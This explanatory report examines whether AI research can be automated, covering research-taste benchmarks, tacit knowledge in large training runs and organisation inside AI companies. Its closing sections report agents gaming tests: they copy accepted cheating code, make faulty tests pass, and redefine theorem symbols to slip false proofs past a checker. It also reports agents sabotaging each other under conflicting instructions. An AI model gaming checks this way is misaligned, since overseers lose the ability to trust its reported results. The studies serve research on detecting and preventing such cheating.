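Erdil and Barnett also differ from AI researchers on which tasks are hard to automate. They count generating ideas, forming hypotheses and analysing data among the work that looked most open to automation. Owen's interviewees thought choosing directions and interpreting results would be among the hardest tasks to automate, and in 2026 OpenAI's researchers still seldom gave high-level planning to agents. If Erdil and Barnett were right about ideas, AI research without its physical tasks looks fairly narrow, and their analysis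 supports premise 2. If the interviewees were right, the objection has to rest mainly on judgment about what to try and what to believe, which takes only a small part of a researcher's week.

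## Research taste, or judging what to try and what to believe

AI researchers use "research taste" to mean skill at choosing promising questions and experiments and at interpreting ambiguous results. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) divides it into strategic taste, which is choosing what problem to work on, and tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it. AI systems have recently become very good at part of tactical taste. The evidence on strategic taste is weaker, partly because experts often disagree about what a good choice is.

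### The decisions that need taste

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) includes a sample task that illustrates these decisions. A researcher gets about five billion tokens (words or parts of words) of raw web text in nine languages and has to pick 500 million of them to train a small model. The score is the model's prediction error, averaged with equal weight for each language, but the pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu.

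The researcher might start by filtering out spam, or by repeating the Zulu text several times. If the error then falls slightly, the researcher has to judge whether the improvement is real, because training the same model twice from different random numbers gives slightly different results. After two spam filters have failed, the researcher has to decide whether to try a third or give up. The task's designers have already made the biggest decision, that this error is worth reducing. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) writes that even if AI fully automated the safety research whose results are numbers, people would still have to decide which numbers are worth raising.

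Taste differs from having ideas, since a researcher with plenty of them still has to pick the good ones. It also differs from reasoning, because the known facts usually don't settle which ideas are good. Two researchers can reason equally well from the same results and choose different experiments. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a similar gap in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which it says solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. That is one commentator's impression, and it concerns judgment in general rather than research. Still, more reasoning seems to help with taste. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think for much longer between experiments, it began to write down predictions in advance and list the conditions under which it would abandon an experiment. It then needed about 28% less compute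 for the same result, although the margin of error includes no gain.

### What taste is worth when compute is scarce

Suppose a company has enough compute for 100 experiments. If 2% of the ideas it tests work, it gets two advances, and if 6% work, it gets six. Writing the code ten times faster wouldn't change either number, because compute limits how many experiments the company can run. At 2%, it would need compute for 300 experiments to get six advances.

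Skill at interpreting results matters just as much here. Suppose 5% of the ideas that don't work look like improvements by luck. If the company tries 100 ideas and two work, the 98 failures will produce about five false gains, so most of its apparent advances won't be real. Repeating each of the seven promising experiments once would expose nearly all the false gains.

The AI Futures Project's model of AI progress treats research taste as a quantity that grows with AI's general capability. According to Jaffe and Sherburn, the model's forecast of how fast AI improves after taking over all coding depends heavily on how quickly taste grows. Better taste gets more progress out of each experiment, which leads to better models, which have better taste. The group uses the term "taste-only singularity" for the case where improvements in taste alone make each doubling of AI's boost to research come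 sooner than the last. For example, if the first doubling took 12 months and each later one took 20% less time than the one before, any number of doublings would fit into five years, though a real company would run into other limits first.

A taste-only singularity occurred in 51% of simulations with the settings that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's creators, used in August 2026. Until then, forecasters had set such numbers by expert judgment because they had no direct measurement.

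### Choosing experiments

TasteVal is an attempt at that measurement. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight tasks, in areas such as selecting training data and making models resist malicious prompts, and kept them secret so that models could not have seen solutions. The model being tested describes experiments in words and interprets the results, while a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code, so a model can't do well just by being a good programmer. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on a single AI chip. At least two experts attempted each task with the same coding agent and the same limits, and Jaffe and Sherburn compare models with the best human attempt.

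The score is a ratio:

taste multiplier = chip hours the expert needs ÷ chip hours the model needs

Both times are for reaching the final result of whichever did worse. If the expert needs 40 hours to get there and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Doubling taste in this sense is worth as much as a chip that runs twice as fast.

GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the quality of their final results doubled only about every 15 months both before and after that date, so the recent jump is mostly in how soon models reach a good result.

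The models did this without inventing anything. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 submissions, and none contained a component missing from the published literature, nor did any of the experts' submissions. Most of the better attempts combined known techniques.

Models were worse than the experts at deciding what to believe. The experts with the strongest attempts first measured how much results varied between runs, then ignored any gain from a single run that was smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with different random seeds, and this kind of poor judgment also spoils longer agent projects. The model also seldom abandoned an idea partway through, and usually cancelled a run only because of a bug.

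All the tasks came with a reliable score, which real research often lacks. On four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method and the practice scores, and Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, and the experts never attempted the harder version. Both models sensibly built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public data that resembled what it guessed was in the hidden test. The older Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of the training data it was given, and scores on that data often predicted the final score poorly.

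Jaffe and Sherburn then put their growth rate into the AI Futures Project's model, using the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure general capability. Under Kokotajlo's settings, taste doubled with about every 8 points on that index, while the TasteVal results suggested every 4.6. The faster rate raised the share of simulations with a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88% and moved the median arrival of superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that skill at choosing problems, which they did not test, improves just as fast.

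### Choosing research questions

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) came closer to testing that skill in *TASTE*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research and asked ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other. A model has to pick the proposal that this researcher preferred.

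The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimated that other experienced researchers would pick it 77% of the time. No other model did clearly better than guessing, although most of them came out in 2026, when TasteVal scores were rising quickly.

With only 92 pairs, Fable 5's score has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Part of its shortfall comes from a specific bias. The LessWrong post on *TASTE* reports that Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies it got only about four of the other 18 right. In those 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question, and models tended to favour the one that answered it more directly, despite instructions not to. Simply hiding the question improved their accuracy on these pairs by 17 points, so the bias doesn't suggest a deep lack of judgment.

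The experts' labels are noisy too. Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. If every pair has a right answer and researchers make independent mistakes, 53% agreement means that each is right about 62% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% when researchers had discussed the proposals and were strongly confident, and rose further when the scores were at least two points apart. The estimate of 77% therefore applies to pairs in which somebody saw a clear difference, and experts would probably do much worse on closely matched pairs.

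Baig and colleagues traced 17% of the disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal, which more careful reading could prevent. Another 23% came from different expectations about what would work, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility. Results could eventually settle the disputes about what works, but there may be no correct answer about how much weight novelty deserves.

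Readers of the LessWrong post objected that the researchers had discussed their judgments while the models had not. They also objected that both had too little time; by one estimate, the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal. One of the benchmark's creators accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals.

A test in political science found a similar gap between choosing questions and designing studies. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with a leading scholar's published work. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

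Mahajan and colleagues tried to avoid relying on expert opinion by asking models to predict which papers would gain citations fastest. The models did badly, but the researchers suspect that citations are a poor measure of a project's worth.

### Predicting which idea will work

Some researchers have instead checked models' judgments against experimental results. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers, removed the results, and asked models which method had done better. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. It then chose correctly in 77% of 1,585 pairs that each included an idea published after its original training data ended.

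Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 got about 52% right. Guessing at random each time would have scored 25%, because Wen and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the right method both times. They call GPT-4.1's result no better than guessing, which is too harsh.

On 45 pairs about language models, the trained system got 64.4% right. Five experts judged each pair, taking about nine minutes each, and their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, or on seven fewer pairs than the system. The experts agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, but five people tossing coins would agree with their majority about 69% of the time, because each person's own vote helps to form it. The experts therefore shared few intuitions about these pairs, and the ones they did share didn't help them choose correctly.

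Published papers may contain clues that untested ideas lack, so Wen and colleagues also tested the system on unpublished projects, some proposed by people and some by AI. It correctly predicted whether the new idea would beat the existing method in 21 of 33 cases. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each project to get the actual result.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, got a similar result from a far smaller model. They assembled 11,488 pairs from public rankings of language-processing methods and used most of them to train Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B. It scored 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5, which had no special training. The test somewhat favored the trained model, because its ideas came from the same rankings and years as the training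 examples. On Wen and colleagues' test, which also covers other areas of AI, the best trained version scored 67.5%.

The trained model did much worse on subjects such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. Training still helped a great deal, since the best trained version got 49% right and the untrained model at most 13%. But GPT-5 got 46%, so the trained model's lead over it nearly disappeared. These pairs were also harder, since they included near ties that the main test left out.

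### General judgment or a trained skill

If taste is a form of general judgment, AI should acquire it at about the same time as good judgment in law or business, and studying past experiments should add little. Automating AI research would then require one of the hardest parts of general intelligence, as the critics say. If taste is instead a skill that comes from seeing many results, a model trained on past experiments should show better taste than a more capable model without that training, but mainly in the field it trained on. AI should also acquire taste later in fields where results are rare or slow to arrive.

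For choosing between methods, the evidence favours the second view. A small trained model clearly beat GPT-5 at predicting results in its own field, but was barely ahead on unfamiliar subjects. Training a model to explain its choices didn't help either. Wen and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 reached 77% accuracy when trained on results alone, but only 48% when also trained on its own written reasoning. In Mule and colleagues' study, the version that did best on unfamiliar pairs often gave worthless reasons, such as calling one idea "more recent" when the descriptions contained no dates.

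Some general ability is still necessary. The same training improved the older GPT-3.5 only from 45% to 54%. Wen and colleagues attribute this small gain to the model's weaker reasoning and out-of-date knowledge of the field.

TasteVal's results are harder to interpret. Before December 2025, a doubling of taste coincided with a rise of nearly 16 points on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Since then, it has coincided with a rise of fewer than five. This change would have no obvious reason if taste simply followed general ability. But Jaffe and Sherburn think AI companies may not yet be training models for taste directly. If so, the gains in taste are a by-product of broader progress, which fits the view of taste as general judgment.

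AI may no longer need human direction in research where results can be scored. Anthropic had agents develop ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in AI models and gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to do the same. The best agents outperformed the researchers, and starting from the researchers' ideas did not improve the agents' performance.

Strategic taste will be harder to train in this way. A company can learn from thousands of small experiments, but it rarely decides whether to spend a year on a new kind of model, and it never finds out what the rejected option would have produced. Expert opinion is a poor substitute for results. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of researchers' preferences, the models often just looked for techniques that particular researchers liked. One of the benchmark's creators expects companies to get much better at training taste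 where results are easy to check, but is unsure how much this will help where they are hard to check.

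## Unwritten know-how in training large models

Researchers develop much of their judgment by watching experiments succeed and fail, and they can't always explain what they learned. Know-how that people use but haven't written down, or can't, is called tacit knowledge. Critics of the single-threshold argument expect AI research to depend heavily on it, especially in the largest training runs, and doubt that a model can learn it from text.

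### Drivers, lasers and bombs

The idea comes from the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." One of his examples was driving, which nobody learns from the theory of the motorcar. The economist Autor applied this to automation in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). A programmer has to spell out the rules of a task for a machine to do it, but people do many tasks by rules they can't state.

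In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied unwritten know-how in laboratories. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory had announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that ran at atmospheric pressure. Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and at five in North America. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone from one.

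In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins gave an example of what the papers left out. A circuit diagram shows that a wire joins the capacitor to the top electrode, but not how long the wire should be. Anyone working from the diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. That made the wire too long, and its inductance, which opposes sudden changes in current, stopped the laser from working. People who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold the capacitor near the electrode. Builders also wasted effort on details that didn't matter. One laboratory could not machine its electrodes to the exact curve it thought necessary. Another filed them roughly to shape and an American one used aluminium banister rail, both with complete success.

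Collins later distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is what people can do with their bodies without being able to say how, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a whole society, like the rules of a language. Knowledge of the wire's length was relational, which means it was tacit "for no deep reason", as Collins put it in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*. He thinks people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but sees no way to do this for collective knowledge.

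Nuclear weapons are a larger case. According to Mackenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb in June 1945. Soviet designers set out to copy it and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Missing know-how explains only part of the delay, because the Soviets also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by the war. Mackenzie and Spinardi's interviews are better evidence. American designers had simulation programs of up to a million lines but insisted that these did not replace human judgment, and only a few dozen people were fully experienced.

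However, capable outsiders can evidently work out more for themselves than insiders might expect. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes an American experiment in which three young physicists, chosen because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, had to design one from unclassified sources. The task was limited to a design, which is much less than a working bomb.

### A training run that went wrong

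Companies seldom publish what happens during a training run, but some have. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* announced the release of the day-to-day logbook for OPT-175B, a language model from 2022. The run used 992 chips. Over two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones, according to the summary *OPT Open Pre-trained Transformer Language Models*. *OPT-175B*, a set of notes based on Meta's records, estimates that the job was running only 52–59% of the time.

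The fullest recent account of a single decision comes from Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University. In summer 2025 it trained a model with 32 billion weights, the adjustable numbers in a network. On most days one person kept the run going, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). The team reused a recipe that had worked for a model a quarter of the size. The loss, or prediction error, fell as expected except for repeated jumps, called loss spikes, after which it recovered.

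The team had to decide whether the spikes mattered. They had published the loss curve and received conflicting advice. According to Marin's informal account, some people said the run was doomed, while others whom the team trusted said privately that it was probably fine. The model was doing better for its compute than the project's earlier ones, so the team continued the run and looked for an easy fix.

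The engineers noticed that spikes tended to follow unusually large adjustments to the weights. At each step, the training program computes a gradient, which indicates how to change every weight. They lowered the limit on the gradient's size from 1.0 to 0.2, which was about its usual size. When that didn't work, they shrank any adjustment that was far above the recent average and, on an outside researcher's advice, began skipping the worst steps. The spikes became milder but continued.

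At around 80,000 steps, the loss jumped and did not return to its old level. The engineers rebuilt the internal state of the optimizer, the part of the program that turns gradients into adjustments. The run was stable for a few thousand steps, then became unstable again. They tried a different optimizer, which seemed to work until the loss began to climb. Since neither improvement lasted, they concluded that the problem was in the network's design, specifically in attention, which controls how much each word's processing draws on other words.

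Attention compares lists of numbers called queries and keys. QK-Norm, a small change described in the explainer *QK-Norm*, rescales both lists before the comparison. The engineers added it and kept the weights they had already trained. The loss rose briefly, recovered within about 10 billion tokens (less than 0.2% of the whole run), and stopped spiking.

Before they started training, Marin's engineers knew from other teams' reports that QK-Norm helps to prevent loss spikes. They thought they could do without it because their smaller model had been stable, as had trial runs of models with 22 and 70 billion weights. Meta also seemed to have trained much larger models without it. The published evidence was mixed, and the engineers lacked a sense of when a known remedy becomes necessary.

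### Secret, unrecorded or inexpressible

Know-how can be missing from papers for different reasons, and the reason determines whether an AI working inside the company can get it.

| Know-how | Why papers omit it | How an AI inside the company could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Someone is withholding it | By reading the company's code and documents |
| Unrecorded | Nobody thought it worth writing down, or noticed that it mattered | By searching logs and chats, asking people, or repeating the experiment |
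| Inexpressible | People can do it but can't say how | By practice, or by training on many examples |

One of the laser scientists told Collins that he had always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". AI companies also have strong commercial reasons to withhold some of what they know, but their secrecy doesn't hinder an AI they use for their own research.

AI research leaves less know-how unrecorded than laser-building does, because its apparatus is mostly software. Laser builders may never write down the length of a wire, but a training program's settings have to be written down for it to run. The company Hugging Face had to restart the training of SmolLM3, a small language model, after a trillion tokens because the results were disappointing. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) explains that the chips sharing the work of each layer had all started from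 the same random seed, when each needed its own. The mistake was in the code, where anyone could have found it. Claude's two-hour search for the setting that was crashing Anthropic's training jobs was the same kind of debugging.

Reading the code isn't always enough to explain why a model performs badly. Near the end of its run, Marin's model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparable model on a test of school mathematics. The engineers found that they had accidentally trained it on the test's questions in a different format, and it now handled the usual format badly. They had since corrected the program to leave those questions out, but the cluster still held an old copy of the data that included them. An AI would have needed access to the cluster to find that copy, but a company can easily grant such access.

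Conversation is harder to capture. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) argue that new science takes shape mostly in conversations within closed groups of experts, which language models don't have access to. Collins once sent gravitational-wave physicists a professionally written paper that attacked their methods. They didn't follow it up, partly because they had never heard of its author or the journal and it resembled other crank papers. A model that knew only the published literature might have taken it seriously. But Collins and Thorne also count emails and text messages between people who already know each other as conversation. An AI company keeps those, and could transcribe its meetings too.

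People can't put the remaining know-how into words. Most of it is judgment, such as an engineer's sense of which loss spikes are harmless, and little of it is physical skill. An AI can't get this know-how by reading instructions, but it might learn it from examples. Autor noted in 2014 that computer scientists were trying to overcome Polanyi's paradox this way, by building machines that infer the rules people follow but can't state.

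Machines have since learned from examples to do things that were standard illustrations of tacit knowledge. Lowney (2026) recalls in *The Rise of the Machine* that both Collins and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus said computers would never drive cars in traffic. Driverless taxis now do so in several cities. Language models have also learned the rules of language, a textbook case of collective knowledge. Collins and Thorne answer that the models imitate what people have written, so they are unreliable where people have not yet written much. Sufficiently good imitation would be enough to automate research, but it needs many examples.

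### Too few runs to learn from

Examples are scarcest for the largest models, because even a rich company does only a few full-size runs a year. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of research ideas. If a company did four full-size runs a year, and each involved ten decisions as hard as the one about QK-Norm, it would need 150 years to collect 6,000 examples.

People can learn from far fewer examples. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how a Moscow group measured how long sapphire crystals vibrate, a result no one in the West could repeat for about 20 years. Physicists in Glasgow succeeded in 1999, after a week in Moscow and two week-long visits from a Moscow colleague. They had never seen the measurement work before then, but they kept trying because they had watched the colleague in the laboratory and trusted him.

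Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) calls training language models a "learning-by-doing discipline" and says that teams that train a model every quarter improve much faster than those that train one a year. Its examples, the Chinese teams behind Qwen and DeepSeek, are weak evidence because both have other advantages, including plenty of compute. But if Hugging Face is right, engineers improve noticeably after only a few runs.

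AI systems are still poor at this kind of learning on the job, which means improving at a particular job by doing it and keeping the improvement. A model's weights normally stay fixed between releases. An agent can watch a training run for days and use what it sees, but afterwards it keeps only the notes that it or its scaffold has saved. Notes can record a lesson such as "use QK-Norm at this size", but an AI can retain judgment that nobody can put into words only if training changes its weights.

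This matters less for models of a given size, because training them has largely become routine. Engineers watched the OPT-175B run around the clock. When the loss spiked, they went back to an earlier saved copy of the model, skipped the data that seemed to have caused the spike, and restarted. DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens without once going back to a saved copy, according to the online textbook *Foundation Model Engineering*. Hugging Face thinks two or three people could now pretrain a model like Meta's Llama 3. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026) is a lesson of about an hour and a half that covers the job from preparing data to automatically restarting crashed runs.

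Frontier companies benefit less from this routine because they keep moving to larger models and new designs. As Collins points out, a developing science always has new experiments that nobody fully understands yet, and scientists can teach some of the necessary skills only in person.

### Ways round the shortage

One reply is that AI can learn most of what it needs from small experiments. Forecasts based on small models can be very accurate. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, May 2026) reports that the Marin project published a predicted loss of 2.252 before it trained a model with 129 billion weights, and that the finished model's loss was lower than predicted. This is better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards because the team committed to a number in advance.

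But predicting the loss of a run that goes well is easier than predicting what will go wrong. The same project's trial runs showed no sign of the spikes, which became serious only after 80,000 steps. Hugging Face also found that changes sometimes helped in small tests but not at full size. Small experiments also take a lot of compute. According to *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, tests and debugging for SmolLM3 used over 160,000 chip-hours, more than half as many as the final run.

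American weapons designers have had to rely on smaller experiments and simulations since full nuclear tests ended in 1992. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* reports that they have great confidence in their weapons, but that this confidence rests partly on how much they agree with one another. AI companies are better off because they eventually do the full-size training run and find out whether they were right.

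A company could also train AI on its own records, including the failures that papers leave out. The evidence that this would work is indirect. GPT-4.1 learned to predict research outcomes from past results, but those results came from published comparisons of methods, and public evidence from the records of large runs is lacking. Records also cover only what the engineers tried, so Marin's records show that QK-Norm stopped the spikes, but not whether better settings would have made it unnecessary.

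AI's most distinctive advantage is that a company can copy a model's weights. In Collins's laser study, four of the 12 transfers of know-how between laboratories required someone to move for a long period. Once one model has learned to manage large training runs, a company can run thousands of copies with the same skill, including the parts the model can't explain. Copying is certain to work, but companies have yet to show publicly that a model can learn from a full-size run as an engineer does, or that they can add the lesson to the shared weights without harming the model's other abilities. Agents have trouble even with explicit knowledge, and have failed to make a method work when given the paper that describes it.

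The single-threshold argument depends largely on whether AI has to learn from as few runs as people do. If it does, AI research requires sample efficiency that would bring a machine close to general intelligence, as the critics say. But AI may be able to make up for slow learning with thousands of small experiments and a complete memory of the company's past runs. This is more plausible for familiar designs, whose problems and fixes are already documented, than for a new design at a size nobody has tried.

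## Communication and organization inside AI companies

Building a frontier model takes a lot of work besides research. People have to divide the compute among teams, choose which changes go into the next big training run, settle arguments about results, hire, and deal with the firms that supply data and chips. Erdil and Barnett listed coordinating with human teams as one of the abilities that research needs. If they are right, a machine needs both social and technical skill to do AI research, which brings it closer to general intelligence. But much of this work may exist only because the researchers are human.

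### From many teams to one model

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer, spent just over a year at OpenAI while it grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people. In a post about leaving, excerpted in *Reflections on OpenAI* (Willison, 2025), he wrote that work usually progresses from small experiments to bigger runs. He said the experiments test the mix of training data as much as the algorithm, and the largest runs are mostly an engineering problem across a huge number of machines, with unexpected failures.

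In Windows Central's *Inside OpenAI's Slack-driven evolution*, French-Owen says that communication, reporting lines and hiring all break down when a company grows as fast as OpenAI did. Research projects there mostly started from the bottom up, and NDTV's *Pretty Workable* reports that they occasionally conflicted with each other.

Nathan Lambert, who worked on open models at the Allen Institute for AI, collected advice on running teams that train frontier models, partly from off-the-record conversations with leaders at frontier companies. He writes in Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* that the bottleneck is combining everyone's work. Improvements have to fit into one of the year's few large pretraining runs. A company can easily hire more people to gather data or write tests, but adding people to the group that makes the final design and data decisions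 seems impossible, so the core teams stay small as the companies grow.

Some of the failures Lambert lists are purely social. Managers include a change so that a colleague can claim a contribution, or a team forces its way into the main project to protect its territory. Leaders sometimes insist on a technique that experiments don't support.

Tülu 3, a post-training project that Lambert worked on, had more than 20 authors. They spent about four months on it in 2024 and evaluated about 1,000 model versions. He thinks two to four engineers could now apply the same approach, because repeating documented work takes about a tenth of the resources. So whom to hire depends on how much of the method is still unknown. He says the hardest part was often keeping everyone focused on a single model for months.

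Teams also compete for resources with the company's products. OpenAI moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT, according to 10 current and former employees cited in Aggregoctt's *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*. Several senior people left over the change, including Jerry Tworek, the vice-president of research.

AI companies also negotiate with outsiders. Lambert writes in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* that companies pay thousands to millions of dollars for training data that looks almost identical to the questions in popular tests. Somebody has to specify that data, check it and agree on a price. Companies that rent their chips need similar agreements with data centre operators.

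### What a lone researcher would still have to do

Some of the work in an AI company is part of the research itself, and some exists only because many people do the research together. One person doing the whole project alone, with unlimited time and a perfect memory, would never hold a meeting, hire anyone or soothe an offended colleague, but would still have to decide which changes to combine.

Suppose a researcher has 20 changes, each of which improved a small model when tested alone. Some will work badly together, perhaps because they fix the same problem in incompatible ways. There are 190 pairs and more than a million possible combinations, so the researcher can test only a few and needs research taste to guess well about the rest. In a company, somebody also has to tell teams that their changes won't be in the model, but that task exists only because the work is divided among teams.

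The lone researcher would also need permission to spend the money, unless it was their own.

| Work | Why people do it now | What happens if AI does the research |
|---|---|---|
| Asking how code works, holding status meetings, finding duplicated projects | Each person knows only part of what the company knows | Most of it disappears if agents can search a complete shared record |
| Hiring and training newcomers | Each person has to learn the job separately | The company starts another copy of the model |
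| Combining changes, reviewing results, settling disagreements | Nobody can do or check everything | Agents have to do it in some other form |
| Dividing compute between research and products, signing contracts, approving releases | Owners provide the money and bear the risk | People keep the final decision unless they choose to give it up |

AI is already replacing some conversations between colleagues. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them, and found that they now turned to Claude first with questions they used to ask colleagues. One employee said they asked Claude 80–90% of their questions. Another said they depended on their team 80% less than before, but called the remaining 20% "crucial". About half of the participants said their collaboration with teammates hadn't changed. Participants weren't anonymous and were assessing their employer's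 product, so they may have overstated Claude's usefulness.

Even identical copies of a model don't automatically share what they learn. Each agent sees only its own task, so it doesn't know what another agent has discovered unless the scaffold passes that on. One Anthropic employee used the term "cold start problem" for a similar gap between themselves and Claude. They knew a great deal about their team's code that Claude didn't, and explaining it could take longer than doing the job. A shared record solves this problem only for knowledge that somebody has put into it.

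### How well agents divide the work

Agents have done best when the work splits easily and one of them is in charge. Glasp's *Agents as Teammates* reports that systems in which a lead agent hands out tasks have worked better than groups of equals that organise themselves. At Anthropic, a lead-agent system beat a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on the company's internal tests. But its job was to find and summarise information, which agents can do by reading about different subjects at the same time, whereas the parts of a training run depend on each other much more.

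Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a larger team of 45 agents. Anthropic gave them a forum and identical instructions to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects and review each other's findings. Another agent then decided which findings were new and valid. A team running on Claude Mythos Preview, the better model, found 266 flaws, while one running on Claude Opus 4.8 found 41. The task is easy to divide among agents, so it isn't a demanding test of cooperation.

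Anthropic also gave three Claude agents incompatible instructions in one software project, without telling them about each other. It found that agents sharing a workspace could fall into escalating conflict and even sabotage. Copies of a model have no careers to protect, which removes one source of office politics. They can still work against each other in a shared codebase if people give them conflicting goals, but a company that wants one good model has little reason to do that.

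In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert argues that similar models tend to find similar solutions, so each extra agent adds less than the last. Better social skills wouldn't make the agents' ideas more varied. Lambert also writes that a researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 tasks a day for agents to do, and he expects AI managers to run into the same problem. Anthropic's 30,000 simultaneous agents suggest that companies can at least find enough tasks, though the number doesn't show how much the last few thousand contribute.

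### Cheating in a shared record

Trust is a harder problem for teams of agents. Researchers who build on each other's work have to know which results to believe, and a shared record can spread bad work as quickly as good work.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing each experiment's design and predictions in advance. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. Vaid instructed the agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents cheated if they made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

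Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams and gave them a file of their teammates' earlier code, which labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw cheating code labelled as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheats didn't always stop agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats in the record still cheated. One possible reason is that agents could learn how to pass the test even from rejected code. Warnings from honest agents worked better when the record hadn't labelled the cheat as accepted. With one unlabelled cheat in view, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat reduced this to 12, and a second reduced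 it to two. When the record labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Not all models have this weakness. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Cheating also varied by problem. In networks of 256 agents, where Vaid planted one cheater and the honest agents gave no warnings, the share of cheats on one problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task had a faulty test that no honest solution could pass. Most research isn't like that, so 94% is a poor guide to how often research agents would cheat.

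But cheating can start without a planted example. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a team of Google DeepMind agents trying to prove mathematical statements. One agent discovered it could redefine the symbols in a theorem, turning an unproven statement into a trivial one that the proof checker would accept. The system automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the trick. After 37 genuine solutions, the team "solved" the other 34 problems in 27 minutes, according to tbreak. About 24% of the agents objected by checking the false proofs, warning others or filing complaints, but they had no tools to stop the cheating.

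The objecting agents could communicate well enough, but they lacked a reliable checker and the power to correct the record. A company can supply both without making the agents more intelligent. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests and letting honest agents reverse an acceptance. In one experiment, a one-line notice that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

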